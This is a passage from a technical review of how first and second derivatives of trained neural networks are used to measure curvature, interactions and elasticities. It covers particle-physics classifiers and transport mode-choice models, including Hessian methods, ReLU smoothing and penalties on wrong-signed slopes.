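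Gao and colleagues also scored single photographs, using the squared difference between a photograph's distance and the average distance. They found that photographs of people and faces scored high in the face and body areas, and photographs of outdoor scenes scored high in the place areas. They interpret a low score as a more linear response, but a photograph whose gradient equals the mean gradient can score high, because its distance of zero may be far below the average distance. The distance itself would rank the photographs by how far the network's local behaviour departs from its average behaviour.

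## Telling curvature in one input from interaction between inputs

The derivative with respect to an input can vary because that input changes (curvature) or because another input changes (interaction). The derivative's mean and standard deviation don't distinguish the two. In the previous section's three-input example, f = 2a + b² + ac, the derivative with respect to a is 2 + c, which varies because of interaction. The derivative of 2a + ½a² is 2 + a, which has the same mean and standard deviation but varies because of curvature.

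Second derivatives do separate the two. They form the Hessian, which for f is

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The diagonal entries measure the curvature in each input, and only b's is nonzero. The 1 in the row for a and the column for c means that raising c by one unit raises the slope in a by one. For a quadratic function of independent standard normal inputs, such as this one, the squared entries in each row add up to the variance of that input's derivative, which is 1 for a, 4 for b and 1 for c. The squared Hessian entries therefore split the variance of each derivative into a part due to curvature and parts due to interactions.

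In most networks the entries change from point to point, so analysts average them. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (Najafi, Luo and Liu, 2025) averages their absolute values. An input's non-linearity score is the average for its diagonal entry, and its interaction score is the sum of the averages for the other entries in its row. For f, inputs a and c each have a non-linearity score of 0 and an interaction score of 1, while b has a non-linearity score of 2 and an interaction score of 0.

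Before differentiating, Najafi and colleagues convert each input to its rank in the data, on a scale from 0 to 1. This changes what the non-linearity score means. If x is a smooth function of a new scale u, and y of a new scale v, the chain rule gives

∂²f/∂u² = ∂²f/∂x² × (dx/du)² + ∂f/∂x × d²x/du²

∂²f/∂u∂v = ∂²f/∂x∂y × dx/du × dy/dv

The first formula has an extra term that the second lacks, so rescaling inputs one at a time can create or remove curvature but not interactions. For example, a network that is linear in income is curved in the rank of income.

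### Differentiating the backward pass

The backward pass is itself a calculation made of sums, products and activation slopes, so software can differentiate it too. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Compute the input gradient.
2. Multiply its entries by the entries of a fixed vector v and add up the results, which gives a single number.
3. Run a backward pass from that number to the inputs.

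The result is the Hessian multiplied by v, called a Hessian-vector product. For f, the gradient is (2 + c, 2b, a). With v = (1, 0, 0), step 2 gives 2 + c, and step 3 gives (0, 0, 1), the first row of the Hessian.

One Hessian-vector product takes a small multiple of the compute for one gradient, and the full Hessian of one output takes one product per input. The image classifier has 150,528 inputs, so each picture needs that many products and yields about 11.3 billion distinct entries. Najafi and colleagues compute only the diagonal by default, to avoid quadratic scaling in the number of inputs. With Hessian-vector products, this mainly saves memory, because each product returns a whole row anyway.

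An analyst who suspects only a few interactions can compute just those. The software library torch-jet calculates vᵀHv, where H is the Hessian, by carrying Taylor coefficients forward through the network. If v has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the result is a diagonal entry of H. With v = (1, 0, 1), the result for f is the sum of the diagonal entries for a and c plus twice their interaction, or 0 + 0 + 2. Subtracting the diagonal entries and halving the remainder gives an interaction of 1.

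### Averaged Taylor coefficients in particle physics

Particle physicists train classifiers to separate collisions that produced a particle of interest (the signal) from all others (the background). They train mostly on simulated collisions, so they need to know which inputs, and which relations between inputs, the simulation has to reproduce accurately. *Identifying the relevant dependencies of the neural network response* (Wunsch, Friese and colleagues, 2018) proposed using second derivatives to find them.

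Wunsch and colleagues expand the network's output as a second-order Taylor series around each test example. The coefficients are the first derivatives, the mixed second derivatives and half of each diagonal second derivative. They average the absolute value of each coefficient over the test data. They call the diagonal terms auto-correlations, though these terms measure the network's curvature and are not correlations in the data.

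They tried the method on four artificial tasks with two inputs. The network had 100 hidden units with the smooth tanh activation and a sigmoid output, and the test set had 100,000 examples. In each task, the signal and background followed normal distributions that differed in position, correlation, both, or spread. Because the distributions are known, we can work out the log-odds that a perfect classifier would compute:

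| Difference between the classes | Exact log-odds | Main coefficients found |
|---|---|---|
| Position: means of 0.5 and −0.5 in both inputs | x₁ + x₂ | First-order, with a smaller cross coefficient |
| Correlation: 0.5 and −0.5 | (4/3)x₁x₂ | Cross coefficient, then first-order |
| Position and correlation | (4/3)(x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂) + 1/3 | First-order early in training, cross coefficient later |
| Spread: variances of 0.5 and 3 | ln 6 − (5/6)(x₁² + x₂²) | First-order and diagonal, with a smaller cross coefficient |

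The method ranked the cross coefficient first in the correlation task, where the log-odds are a pure interaction. It gave the diagonal coefficients more weight in the spread task, where the log-odds are pure curvature.

A large first-order coefficient, meaning a large average absolute derivative, doesn't show that an input is informative without the others. Wunsch and colleagues take these coefficients to indicate the influence of each input's own distribution. But in the correlation task, each input has exactly the same distribution in both classes, so neither is any use alone. The coefficients are still large because the derivative of the log-odds with respect to x₁ is (4/3)x₂, which is rarely zero.

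### Interactions that come from the output scale

The position task has a nonzero cross coefficient even though its log-odds, x₁ + x₂, contain no interaction. Heine's bachelor's thesis from the same Karlsruhe institute, *Illustration of the Neural Network Learning Process during Training* (2019), repeated the task and reported average coefficients of 0.16 (first-order), 0.07 (cross) and 0.04 (diagonal). A perfect classifier would give about 0.16, 0.065 and 0.03. The output sigmoid accounts for both second-order values. The cross coefficient is about twice the diagonal ones only because the Taylor series halves the diagonal derivatives.

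If s is the log-odds and p the probability, the chain rule gives

∂²p/∂x₁∂x₂ = p(1 − p) × ∂²s/∂x₁∂x₂ + p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) × ∂s/∂x₁ × ∂s/∂x₂

When the log-odds are additive, the first term is zero, but the second is zero only if p is one half or one of the inputs has no local effect. Suppose that two risk factors each add 2 to the log-odds of an illness. For a person whose log-odds start at −3, the first factor raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.27 and adding the second raises it to 0.73, so the second factor appears to strengthen the first. For a person whose log-odds start at 0, the probabilities are 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98, so the second factor appears to weaken the first.

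The right scale depends on the question. A doctor deciding whom to treat may care about the probability, but an analyst who wants to know whether the network combines two inputs should differentiate the log-odds or, with several classes, the log ratio of two class probabilities. Najafi and colleagues use the highest class score, but adding the same function of the inputs to every score can change that score's Hessian without changing any probability.

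Transforming the output can remove an interaction. For positive inputs, y = x₁x₂ has an interaction, but ln y = ln x₁ + ln x₂ has none, and both elasticities of y are 1 everywhere. Other interactions remain under any increasing transformation of the output. In f, the slope in a is 2 + c, which changes sign at c = −2. An increasing transformation can't change the sign of a slope, and in an additive function the sign of the slope in a can't depend on c. A change of sign is therefore much stronger evidence of interaction than a non-zero cross derivative.

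### How the coefficients changed during training

Wunsch and colleagues also tracked the coefficients during training on the task that combines position and correlation. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random signal example a higher score than a random background example. Within about 30 training steps, the AUC rose to 0.84 while the first-order coefficients grew. About 100 steps later, the cross coefficient began to grow and the AUC rose a little further, though they don't claim that the growing coefficient caused the improvement. Training ended after 339 steps, with the cross coefficient still changing. They note that the stopping rule could easily have ended training between steps 50 and 100, before the network made much use of the correlation.

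When Heine repeated the experiment, the coefficients for this task matched those for the position task over the first 100 steps. Since the position task has no interaction in its log-odds, the early cross coefficient probably came from the sigmoid. Heine also trained 100 networks per task from different random starts. Their coefficients often differed early on but converged to the same final values. This is encouraging, but the tasks had only two inputs and plentiful data.

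Najafi and colleagues saw a similar order in a network trained on artificial loan data. The interaction scores of two inputs designed to interact stayed low for 60 passes through the data, then rose sharply. Najafi and colleagues describe their results as the first direct evidence that networks learn simple effects before interactions, but Wunsch and colleagues had reported the same pattern seven years earlier.

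### From toy tasks to Higgs bosons

Wunsch and colleagues then used simulated collisions from a 2014 machine-learning competition on detecting Higgs bosons. The 30 inputs gave 30 first-order, 30 diagonal and 435 cross coefficients, 495 in all. The largest was the cross coefficient between the visible mass of two particles and the ratio of their momenta across the beam. The diagonal coefficient of the visible mass ranked sixth, and its first-order coefficient ranked tenth. The angles around the beam carry no information because of the symmetry of the collisions, and the highest-ranked coefficient involving one of them was 82nd.

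A network retrained on only nine highly ranked inputs matched the full network's AUC of 0.92, which is good evidence that the other 21 inputs were dispensable. The exact order of the ranking means less, because it mixes quantities with different units. Wunsch and colleagues standardised the inputs, so first-order coefficients are per standard deviation and second-order ones are per squared standard deviation. Measuring every input in half standard deviations would halve the first-order coefficients and quarter the second-order ones, which would change the ranking.

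Physicists at CMS, a detector at CERN, adopted the method. *Search for a heavy Higgs boson decaying into two lighter Higgs bosons* (2021) used a ranking of single inputs and pairs to choose network inputs. *Measurements of Higgs boson production* (2022) used the averaged coefficients both to choose inputs and to interpret the trained networks. Two estimates of the mass of a particle pair, the mass of a pair of jets, and the relations among these had the most influence. The physicists interpreted a large diagonal coefficient as a sign that the signal peaks at a particular mass. That fits what they knew about the signal, but the coefficient alone doesn't establish a peak, because the softmax output produces diagonal coefficients even when the scores are linear in the inputs.

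*Applications of modern machine learning methods in high-energy physics* (Sowa, 2025) extended the approach, now called Taylor Coefficient Analysis, to graph neural networks, which process objects and the links between them, and to normalizing flows, which model probability distributions.

### Why ReLU networks have no useful Hessian

The networks in the 2018 paper and in the 2021 and 2022 CMS analyses all used tanh. The method fails with ReLUs, because their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. In the hand-worked network, moving from (1, 1) to (2, 1) changes the slope in x₁ from 1 to −0.5, which is curvature, and the slope in x₂ from 2 to 2.5, which is interaction. But software returns a Hessian of zeros at both points.

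Averaging the Hessian over more data doesn't help. A ReLU network bends only at boundaries with no width, and a random point almost never lands on one, so the Hessians being averaged are all zero. *SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about averaging Hessians at random points near an input. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) shows that the Hessian is still meaningful inside an integral. There, the second derivative of a single ReLU is an infinitely narrow spike with an area of 1, equal to the change in slope.

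The failure is harder to notice in a classifier's probabilities. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) notes that the class scores of a ReLU network are linear around each input, and *TASTE* (2026) shows that all the curvature that software finds in the probabilities then comes from the softmax. If the score of the hand-worked network at (2, 1) is a log-odds, the cross derivative of the probability p is 0.074. This is only the product of the two first derivatives and a factor that depends on p, although it looks like an ordinary interaction.

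This matters for a later CMS analysis, *Measurement of the tt̄H and tH production rates* (2024), which used a Taylor expansion as one of several ways to rank inputs. Its networks used ReLUs or leaky ReLUs, which have a small slope instead of a zero slope for negative values. Any second-order terms in that ranking could come only from the output function.

### Smoothing the activations

The simplest fix is to use a smooth activation from the start. For a trained ReLU network, Najafi and colleagues keep the weights and replace each ReLU with SoftPlus, (1/β)ln(1 + e^(βa)), which approaches ReLU as β grows. The result can depend heavily on β. At (2, 1) in the hand-worked network, the interaction between x₁ and x₂ is 0.385 with β = 1 and 0.0007 with β = 10. A small β also changes the network's output, which is 2.39 instead of 2.5 with β = 1. Analysts who use this method should report β and check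 that the predictions have barely changed.

SoftPlus smooths each hidden unit separately, so its effect on the output of a deep network is hard to predict. Torop and colleagues showed this with a ReLU network trained on data whose true interaction was 5, 3, 12 and −10 in the four quarters of the input plane. At the centre, a method that treats all directions equally should return the average, 2.5. The SoftPlus version returned 2.5 only over a short range of β.

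### Comparing gradients at separated points

Comparing first derivatives at points some distance apart detects bends. In the hand-worked network, moving x₁ from 1 to 2 changes the slope in x₁ by −1.5 and the slope in x₂ by +0.5. One extra backward pass gives a whole row of a finite-step Hessian. The analyst chooses the step in the units of the input, which is easier to justify than choosing a value of β.

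Torop and colleagues use random steps in all directions at once. Each step δ comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and they compute the gradient at x + δ. Their estimate of the Hessian entry for inputs i and j is

average of δⱼ × ∂f/∂xᵢ(x + δ) / σ²

This is the slope of a regression line that predicts the derivative for input i from the step in input j. They prove that its expected value equals the Hessian of a smoothed network, whose output at each point is a weighted average of the original network's outputs nearby. On the four-quarter data, their estimate stayed close to 2.5 for all but the smallest values of σ.

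The size of the curvature estimate still depends on the width σ, which the analyst chooses. For a single ReLU at its switching point, the estimate is 0.40/σ, so halving σ doubles it. This is because the slope changes by a fixed amount at the bend, and σ sets the distance over which that change is spread.

The same regression works over a whole data set. In the three-input example, the derivative with respect to a forms a straight line when plotted against c and shows no pattern when plotted against a. Plotting the derivative is useful because a regression slope can miss an interaction. For the function ac², the derivative with respect to a is c², which depends only on c, yet its regression slope on c is zero when c is standard normal.

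### Integrated Hessians

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, average second derivatives along a path. They start from integrated gradients, which divide the difference between the outputs at a baseline and at the actual input among the inputs. Each input's share is itself a function of all the inputs, so they apply the method again to the shares. For two different inputs i and j, with x′ as the baseline, the result is

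Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ × ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ

where α and β are positions along the path, not the SoftPlus setting. The diagonal entries have an additional first-derivative term, and all the entries together add up to the difference between the two outputs.

Using a path allows the method to find interactions that a Hessian at the data points misses. Janizek and colleagues describe a network whose output is high when exactly one of two yes/no inputs is on. The network is flat at all four combinations of inputs, so its Hessian is zero at each of them. But the path from "both off" to "both on" crosses a region where the output curves, so the method gives a negative interaction.

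Integrating a ReLU network's second derivatives along a path still gives zero, because they are zero almost everywhere. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists twice-differentiability along the path among the method's assumptions, and Janizek and colleagues satisfy it by replacing ReLU with SoftPlus. For a one-layer network, they prove that the number of points needed along the path grows at most with the square of the parameter that controls how closely SoftPlus approximates ReLU. By that bound, an approximation ten times closer could need a hundred times as many points.

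In a network that predicts how leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs, the drug Venetoclax generally increased the predicted response, but by varying amounts. The method attributed part of this variation to a negative interaction with a second drug, Artemisinin, and external data on the two drugs supported the finding.

Unlike the Hessian's entries, these don't separate interaction between inputs from each input's own effect. For f = 2a + b² + ac, with a baseline of zero and all three inputs equal to 1, the output rises by 4. The diagonal entries are 2.25 for a, 1 for b and 0.25 for c, and the two off-diagonal entries for a and c are 0.25 each. The product ac contributes 1 to the output, but the method assigns half of that to the diagonal, so c appears to have an effect of its own when it has none. The diagonal entries also combine linear effects with curvature, so a has a larger entry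 than b even though f is curved only in b.

Four forward passes measure the joint effect directly. With b fixed at 1, changing a and c together from 0 to 1 raises f by 3. Changing only a raises it by 2, and changing only c doesn't change it, so the joint effect is 3 − 2 − 0 = 1. The same calculation for the hand-worked network, with both inputs rising from 1 to 2, gives a joint effect of 0.5 and doesn't require smoothing the ReLUs.

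## Elasticities from neural networks in travel-choice studies

Transport researchers have used neural-network elasticities more directly than researchers in any other field. They want to know how travellers would respond to a higher fare or a slower bus, and they have decades of logit estimates for comparison. They can also easily spot elasticities with the wrong sign, because making an option slower or more expensive should make travellers less likely to choose it.

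### Distance and travel mode in Montréal

Wong and Farooq had data on 293,330 trips that a smartphone app recorded in Greater Montréal. Only 58,034 trips had complete information, including travel mode and purpose.

The restricted Boltzmann machine has a layer of visible units, which hold the facts about a trip, and a layer of hidden units, each of which is on or off. Weights connect every visible unit to every hidden unit, but units in the same layer are not connected, hence "restricted". The weights assign an energy to each combination of visible and hidden values, and combinations with lower energy are more probable. Training starts from a real trip, samples hidden values based on it, and generates an artificial trip from those values. The weights are then adjusted to make the real trip more probable and the artificial one less probable. To get mode probabilities, we hold the other facts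 about the trip fixed and compare how probable the model makes each of the four modes.

The distance elasticities given earlier averaged −0.635 for driving (standard deviation across trips 0.535) and −0.084 for walking (0.336). Wong and Farooq do not report how much the elasticities varied between training runs, or any test of linearity.

If the elasticities followed a normal distribution, the driving elasticity would be positive for about 12 per cent of trips and the walking elasticity for about 40 per cent. A positive walking elasticity means that people are more likely to walk when a trip is longer, which is hard to believe. Wong and Farooq attribute the low average for walking to the shortness of walking trips. That explanation works if they averaged only over trips that people walked, but they don't say whether they did. Across all trips, many of which are too long to walk, the walking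 probability should respond strongly to distance. Their comparison of driving with public transport has better support. The driving probability fell faster with distance, which fits the location records showing that people used commuter trains for longer trips.

### One network trained a hundred times

*Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis*, by Shenhao Wang, Qingyi Wang and Jinhua Zhao, measured how much results vary from one training to another. In a 2017 survey in Singapore, 2,073 people each chose between walking, public transport, ride hailing, driving and an autonomous vehicle for seven hypothetical trips. The survey gave 8,418 usable answers, each with 25 inputs. The researchers tried 100 random combinations of hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the number of layers. They kept the combination that predicted best, a ReLU network with five hidden layers,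 and trained it another 100 times on the same 5,050 answers.

The table gives seven of the 14 own elasticities. The last column is the proportion of networks that would have a positive elasticity if the elasticities were normally distributed.

| Input | Mean own elasticity | Standard deviation across trainings | Implied share with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking time | −5.3 | 6.9 | 22% |
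| Public transport fare | −4.3 | 9.6 | 33% |
| Time in public transport | −1.6 | 9.0 | 43% |
| Time in ride-hailing car | −5.9 | 9.4 | 27% |
| Driving cost | −1.9 | 5.0 | 35% |
| Walking time when driving | −0.4 | 3.8 | 46% |
| Time in autonomous vehicle | −4.5 | 6.8 | 25% |

All 14 averages are negative, as expected, but each is smaller in magnitude than its standard deviation. An analyst who trained the network only once could therefore easily have reported that slower public transport attracts passengers. However, a few extreme networks may account for much of the spread, in which case fewer networks have the wrong sign than the last column implies.

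The average of 100 trainings is much more stable than a single result, because its standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation. For walking time, the average is −5.3 with a standard error of 0.7. Two of the 14 averages, for time in public transport and for walking time when driving, are within two standard errors of zero. These standard errors cover only the randomness of training, and variation between samples of travellers would add to them.

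Accuracy did not help in choosing between the networks. Wang and colleagues picked three that predicted 60.2, 59.5 and 58.6 per cent of new choices correctly. They plotted the probability of driving against its cost, with the other inputs at their averages, and got very different curves. In the most accurate network, the probability fell from 96.6 to 7.8 per cent as the cost rose from $7 to $9. In the least accurate, the probability rose steeply at costs above $25, where the survey had few responses.

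The paper also gives the steepest slope of the first curve as about 6.5 percentage points per dollar. This can't be right, because a fall of 88.8 points over $2 requires a slope of at least 44 points per dollar somewhere in that range. A footnote attributes the mismatch to the difference between arc and point elasticities, but that difference can't reconcile the two figures.

Predicted market shares were far more stable than elasticities. Driving's share averaged 46.9 per cent across the training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and the true share was 44.5 per cent. Networks that predict similar driving shares can therefore still give different estimates of how many people would stop driving if it cost more.

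### The value of time

The value of time is the amount a traveller would pay to save an hour. Planners use it to judge whether a faster road or railway is worth its cost. In a network, the value of time is the derivative of an option's probability with respect to travel time, divided by the derivative with respect to cost. For the commuter in the earlier example, the ratio is 0.045/0.4, which is $0.1125 per minute, or $6.75 per hour.

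Calculating the value of time as a ratio of the time and cost derivatives magnifies errors in them. If the cost derivative is close to zero, the value of time is very large. If one derivative has the wrong sign, the value of time is negative. If both do, the signs cancel and the result looks normal, so counting negative values of time misses these faults.

The value of time varied widely across the 100 Singapore networks and was sometimes negative, even after Wang and colleagues cut the most extreme values from their plot. They also calculated a value for each person in one of the networks. The median was $26.8 per hour in the training data and $27.8 in the test data, but a sizeable share of people had negative values, which would mean they would pay to make a trip longer.

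They consider the median reasonable because it falls between $5.7 and $70 per hour, a range derived from earlier studies and the average American wage. This is weak support because the top of the range is about twelve times the bottom, the travellers were in Singapore, and the median comes from just one of 100 training runs.

### Three explanations for the unreliable results

Wang and colleagues blame sensitivity to hyperparameters, non-identification and local irregularity.

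The results depended heavily on the hyperparameters. Among 100 networks with random hyperparameters, some had flat driving curves, and the average predicted share for driving was 80.4 per cent, compared with a true share of 44.5 per cent. Choosing the hyperparameters by predictive accuracy removed most of this error.

Non-identification means that different functions fit the data about equally well. Wang and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem, in which training from different starting weights stops at different local minima of the error. A better training algorithm would help if one function fitted clearly better than the rest, but not if the survey contained too little information to choose between them, as in the earlier example of two identical inputs.

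Local irregularity means that a function which is sensible overall has very steep or wrongly sloped stretches, such as the sudden fall between $7 and $9 and the rise above $25. Local irregularity overlaps with non-identification, since bumps in different places in different networks also create spread across training runs. Another reason to expect both problems is that a small error in a curve can be a large error in its slope.

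### Averaging the networks

The simplest remedy is to train the network many times and average the results. An analyst can average the elasticities, or average the probability curves and then calculate one elasticity, but the two methods give different answers. If one network predicts a probability of 0.8 with an elasticity of −0.5, and another predicts 0.2 with an elasticity of −4, the mean elasticity is −2.25. The elasticity of the averaged curve is −1.2, because each network's elasticity is weighted by its predicted probability, just as each traveller's is in the elasticity of total demand.

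In the Singapore study, the averaged driving curve was smoother than the individual ones and fell most between driving costs of about $5 and $20. But averaging can't remove errors that most of the networks share. The averaged curve still rose slightly at costs above $25, and the averaged probability of taking public transport fell as driving costs rose above $20, although some people who give up driving should switch to public transport.

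The cross elasticities show the same limit. Making one option worse should make the others more likely, so the cross elasticities for times and costs should be positive, but 16 of the 56 averages are negative. For example, a 1 per cent rise in the price of ride hailing lowers the probability of walking by an average of 2.4 per cent, about three standard errors from zero.

Wang, Wang and Zhao (2020) added data on real trips in London to the published version of their study. They concluded that the results are unreliable mainly when the sample is small, and that larger samples, better hyperparameters, averaging and regularisation (adding a penalty to the training loss to discourage unwanted functions) all help.

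### Penalising slopes with the wrong sign

Feng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in another paper with the main title *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis*, designed such a penalty for the input gradient. They first defined two measures of how often a network's response to cost or time makes sense:

- Strong regularity is the share of travellers for whom raising an option's cost or time lowers its predicted probability.
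- Weak regularity also counts travellers for whom the probability stays the same.

In practice, they calculate the slope from a finite step, and set the thresholds slightly below and slightly above zero.

Their most direct penalty sums the wrong-signed own derivatives of the probabilities and adds this sum, multiplied by a weight λ, to the training loss. A derivative of +0.2 adds 0.2λ to the loss, and a negative derivative adds nothing. One variant uses derivatives of the scores instead, and another uses derivatives of the log-likelihood.

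They tested the penalties on travel surveys from Chicago and London, with samples of 10,000 and 1,000 trips. In a harder test, they trained networks on cheaper trips and tested them on the most expensive fifth, ranked by driving cost in Chicago and by public transport fare in London. The table gives results for the penalty on probabilities, averaged over ten trainings. The log-likelihood sums the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the actual choices, so values closer to zero are better.

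| Test data | Strong regularity, no penalty | Strong regularity, penalty | Log-likelihood, no penalty | Log-likelihood, penalty | Log-likelihood, logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 10,000 trips | 0.888 | 0.990 | −1,352 | −1,344 | −1,426 |
| London, 10,000 trips | 0.950 | 0.994 | −1,292 | −1,289 | −1,367 |
| Chicago, 1,000 trips | 0.664 | 0.985 | −375 | −368 | −380 |
| London, 1,000 trips | 0.904 | 0.999 | −323 | −329 | −331 |
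| Chicago, expensive trips | 0.317 | 0.857 | −1,356 | −1,244 | −2,026 |
| London, expensive trips | 0.185 | 0.968 | −1,138 | −1,110 | −1,302 |

The penalty greatly improved the signs and usually improved the predictions a little. In the small London sample, however, this version made the log-likelihood worse, although the version based on scores improved it. Feng and colleagues' conclusion that the penalty never reduces predictive power is therefore slightly too strong.

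The last row gives the strongest reason not to rely on accuracy alone. On expensive trips, the network without a penalty predicted choices better than the logit model did, but it responded sensibly to a higher fare for fewer than one traveller in five. A planner estimating the effect of raising fares needs the network to work in this range.

Feng and colleagues also tried the more common method of penalising the size of all the derivatives, whatever their sign, but this lowered strong regularity in the large Chicago sample from 0.888 to between 0.706 and 0.857, depending on the version. The penalty flattens the curves. With a large λ, the network barely responds at all, even in the wrong direction, so weak regularity approaches 1 while strong regularity approaches 0.

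### Building in what economists already know

In *Incorporating domain knowledge in deep neural networks for discrete choice models* (2025), Haj-Yahia, Mansour and Toledo used a similar penalty but calculated the slopes from finite steps, such as one minute or one Swiss franc. They also applied it at artificial data points, spaced evenly over the range of each time and cost. These points need no recorded choices, because the penalty only checks whether the probability moves in the right direction. The penalty can therefore guide the network where the survey has few answers.

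The first test of the penalty used simulated choices between a train and a metro, for which the true values of time were known. In 100 simulated data sets of 10,000 choices each, the ordinary network gave a negative value of time in 7.6 per cent of cases on average, and its mean value was too high. As the penalty weight rose to 100, the negative values almost disappeared, the mean moved towards the true value, and the fit hardly changed. Much larger weights damaged the fit. The simulated travellers all disliked longer trips, which is the assumption behind the penalty, so the test is good evidence that the penalty helps when that assumption is true but doesn't show what happens when it is false.

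The real data were 7,778 answers from a 1998 survey in which people chose between a train, a car and the Swissmetro, a proposed new form of transport. The table gives the results for the ordinary network, with the median values of time from the penalised network and a logit model for comparison.

| Option | Wrong sign for time | Wrong sign for cost | Negative value of time | Median value of time (francs per hour) | Median with penalty | Logit |
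|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 15.2% | 2.0% | 15.6% | 23.2 | 26.8 | 118.0 |
| Swissmetro | 23.5% | 20.6% | 31.4% | 20.5 | 39.8 | 84.5 |
| Car | 12.2% | 22.5% | 23.9% | 47.6 | 91.8 | 116.4 |

For the Swissmetro, the shares of time and cost derivatives with the wrong sign add up to 44.1 per cent, but only 31.4 per cent of the values of time are negative. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Haj-Yahia and colleagues counted wrong signs over a range of times and costs, and negative values only at the observed ones. But they suggest that both derivatives had the wrong sign in about 6 per cent of cases, which made the value of time positive and the errors easy to miss.

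The penalty left at most 0.6 per cent of the values negative, but correcting the sign doesn't guarantee the right size. The medians also changed, nearly doubling for the Swissmetro and the car. Earlier Swiss studies estimated the value of time at about 70 francs per hour for this survey and between 10 and 40 elsewhere, so the penalised network's 91.8 for cars looks high.

The penalty had a small, mixed effect on prediction. On new data, accuracy rose from 70.0 to 71.4 per cent, but the average negative log-likelihood worsened from 0.679 to 0.688. Haj-Yahia and colleagues conclude that the penalised network generalises better because its training and test results were closer together, although the ordinary network had a slightly better log-likelihood on the test data. In an earlier version of the work, *Incorporating Domain Knowledge in Deep Neural Networks for Mode Choice Analysis*, Haj Yahia,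 Mansour and Toledo found that the penalty lowered test accuracy by 2.1 points and left one of its 18 sign rules broken.

### Whether a forced sign is still evidence

The sign of an elasticity isn't evidence if the training method enforces it. In the Singapore study, the training method allowed positive elasticities, so the fact that all 14 averages were negative is evidence. A network that can produce only negative elasticities would have given the same signs for any data, including random answers. Feng and colleagues compare their penalty to a Bayesian prior, and a negative result can't confirm a prior that rules out positive values.

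Averaging over several trainings doesn't restore the evidence that a constraint removes, and the average can show an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose an input has no influence, and five trainings give elasticities of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Their mean is zero, which is correct. If a constraint turns the positive values into zeros, the mean becomes −0.6, and adding more trainings would make this false result look more certain.

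A constraint can also hide a conflict with the data by setting the response to an input to zero. Feng and colleagues tested TasteNet, in which a network calculates each person's coefficients for a logit model. In the large Chicago sample, its strong regularity was 0.998 without any constraint. A hard constraint that used a ReLU to keep the cost coefficients from having the wrong sign gave perfect weak regularity, but strong regularity dropped to 0.426 because the constraint set many people's response to cost to zero. An exponential function avoided this because it never makes the response exactly zero, but the model then can't represent anyone as indifferent to cost.

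The data still influence everything that the constraint leaves free, such as the size of an elasticity, the shape of a curve and the differences between people. These results are conditional on the assumed sign. Whether the assumption was reasonable is a separate question, and an analyst can test it in several ways:

- Train the network without the constraint as well, and report how often each sign is wrong.
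- Compare the two networks' log-likelihoods on new data. If the constraint makes predictions clearly worse, the data may contradict it.
- Force the opposite sign and compare again. If the network predicts equally well, the data contain little information about the sign.

A penalty suits these tests better than a hard constraint because strong evidence in the data can outweigh it. Haj-Yahia and colleagues prefer penalties for this reason, and warn that too many rules could cause "tunnel vision", in which a model only confirms what its designers expected. Some people enjoy travelling or work on the train, so a few negative values of time could be real. Hardly anyone enjoys waiting, so Haj-Yahia and colleagues suggest that a stronger penalty may be appropriate there.

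### Reliability in 2025 and 2026

Even in recent studies, elasticities from unconstrained networks are not trustworthy for individual travellers, though their averages and medians are often plausible. The most dependable results come from models in which researchers fixed part of the structure in advance.

In *Designing Graph Convolutional Neural Networks for Discrete Choice with Network Effects* (2025), a study of travel in New York, a general-purpose graph network gave some travellers a higher utility for slower or more expensive trips, while a network designed around choice theory rarely did. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025), also a study of New York travel, compared a structured model with a fully connected network. The two models predicted about equally well, but only the structured model gave sensible average values of time.

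*DeepLogit* (2025) reports point elasticities for several models of route choice in Singapore. Two had positive elasticities for travel time on trips shorter than 40 minutes, another had positive fare elasticities just above the minimum fare, and several gave implausible results for walking time. In *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* (2026), an ordinary network also did not consistently give times and costs sensible signs, although its accuracy was not far from the other models'.

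Median values of time can make a network look better than it is. *Alternative Graph Neural Networks* (2025) found that most models' medians were close to those of logit models, but it included only travellers for whom both derivatives had the right sign. The share of travellers who met this condition varied considerably between models, especially for cars. Studies that report such medians should always report the share of travellers excluded as well.

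Larger, pretrained models have the same weakness. *Auditing and Fixing Economic Validity in Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice* (2026) tested two tabular foundation models, which learn from many data tables before an analyst applies them to a new one. The models responded in the wrong direction in up to half of the test cases, and 40 to 65 per cent of the values of time were negative, depending on the travel mode. The models also gave some probability to unavailable options. The paper proposes estimating an ordinary utility model first, freezing it, and then adding the foundation model's predictions as a correction.

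*Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees* (2026) points out that even when networks are built to respond only in the right direction, the value of time must still be calculated from gradients, separately for each traveller. The paper's own model takes the value of time from two fixed coefficients, which makes it stable and easy to interpret. But if the foundation model's predictions also change with the fare, the coefficients describe only part of the combined model's response.

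Adding structure to a model can also make its results vary less between training runs. *Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2026) modelled how shops order stock, using a network for the cost of holding stock and ordinary parameters for the other costs. It trained the model from 1,000 random starts, and in 383 of them the final error was within 0.5 per cent of the best. Across those 383 solutions, the estimated cost of a shortage averaged 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.008, and the fixed cost of an order averaged 6.79 with a standard deviation of 0.003. The network's curves for holding costs varied visibly, but the same one of two inputs mattered in each solution.

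## Whether an accurate network has accurate derivatives

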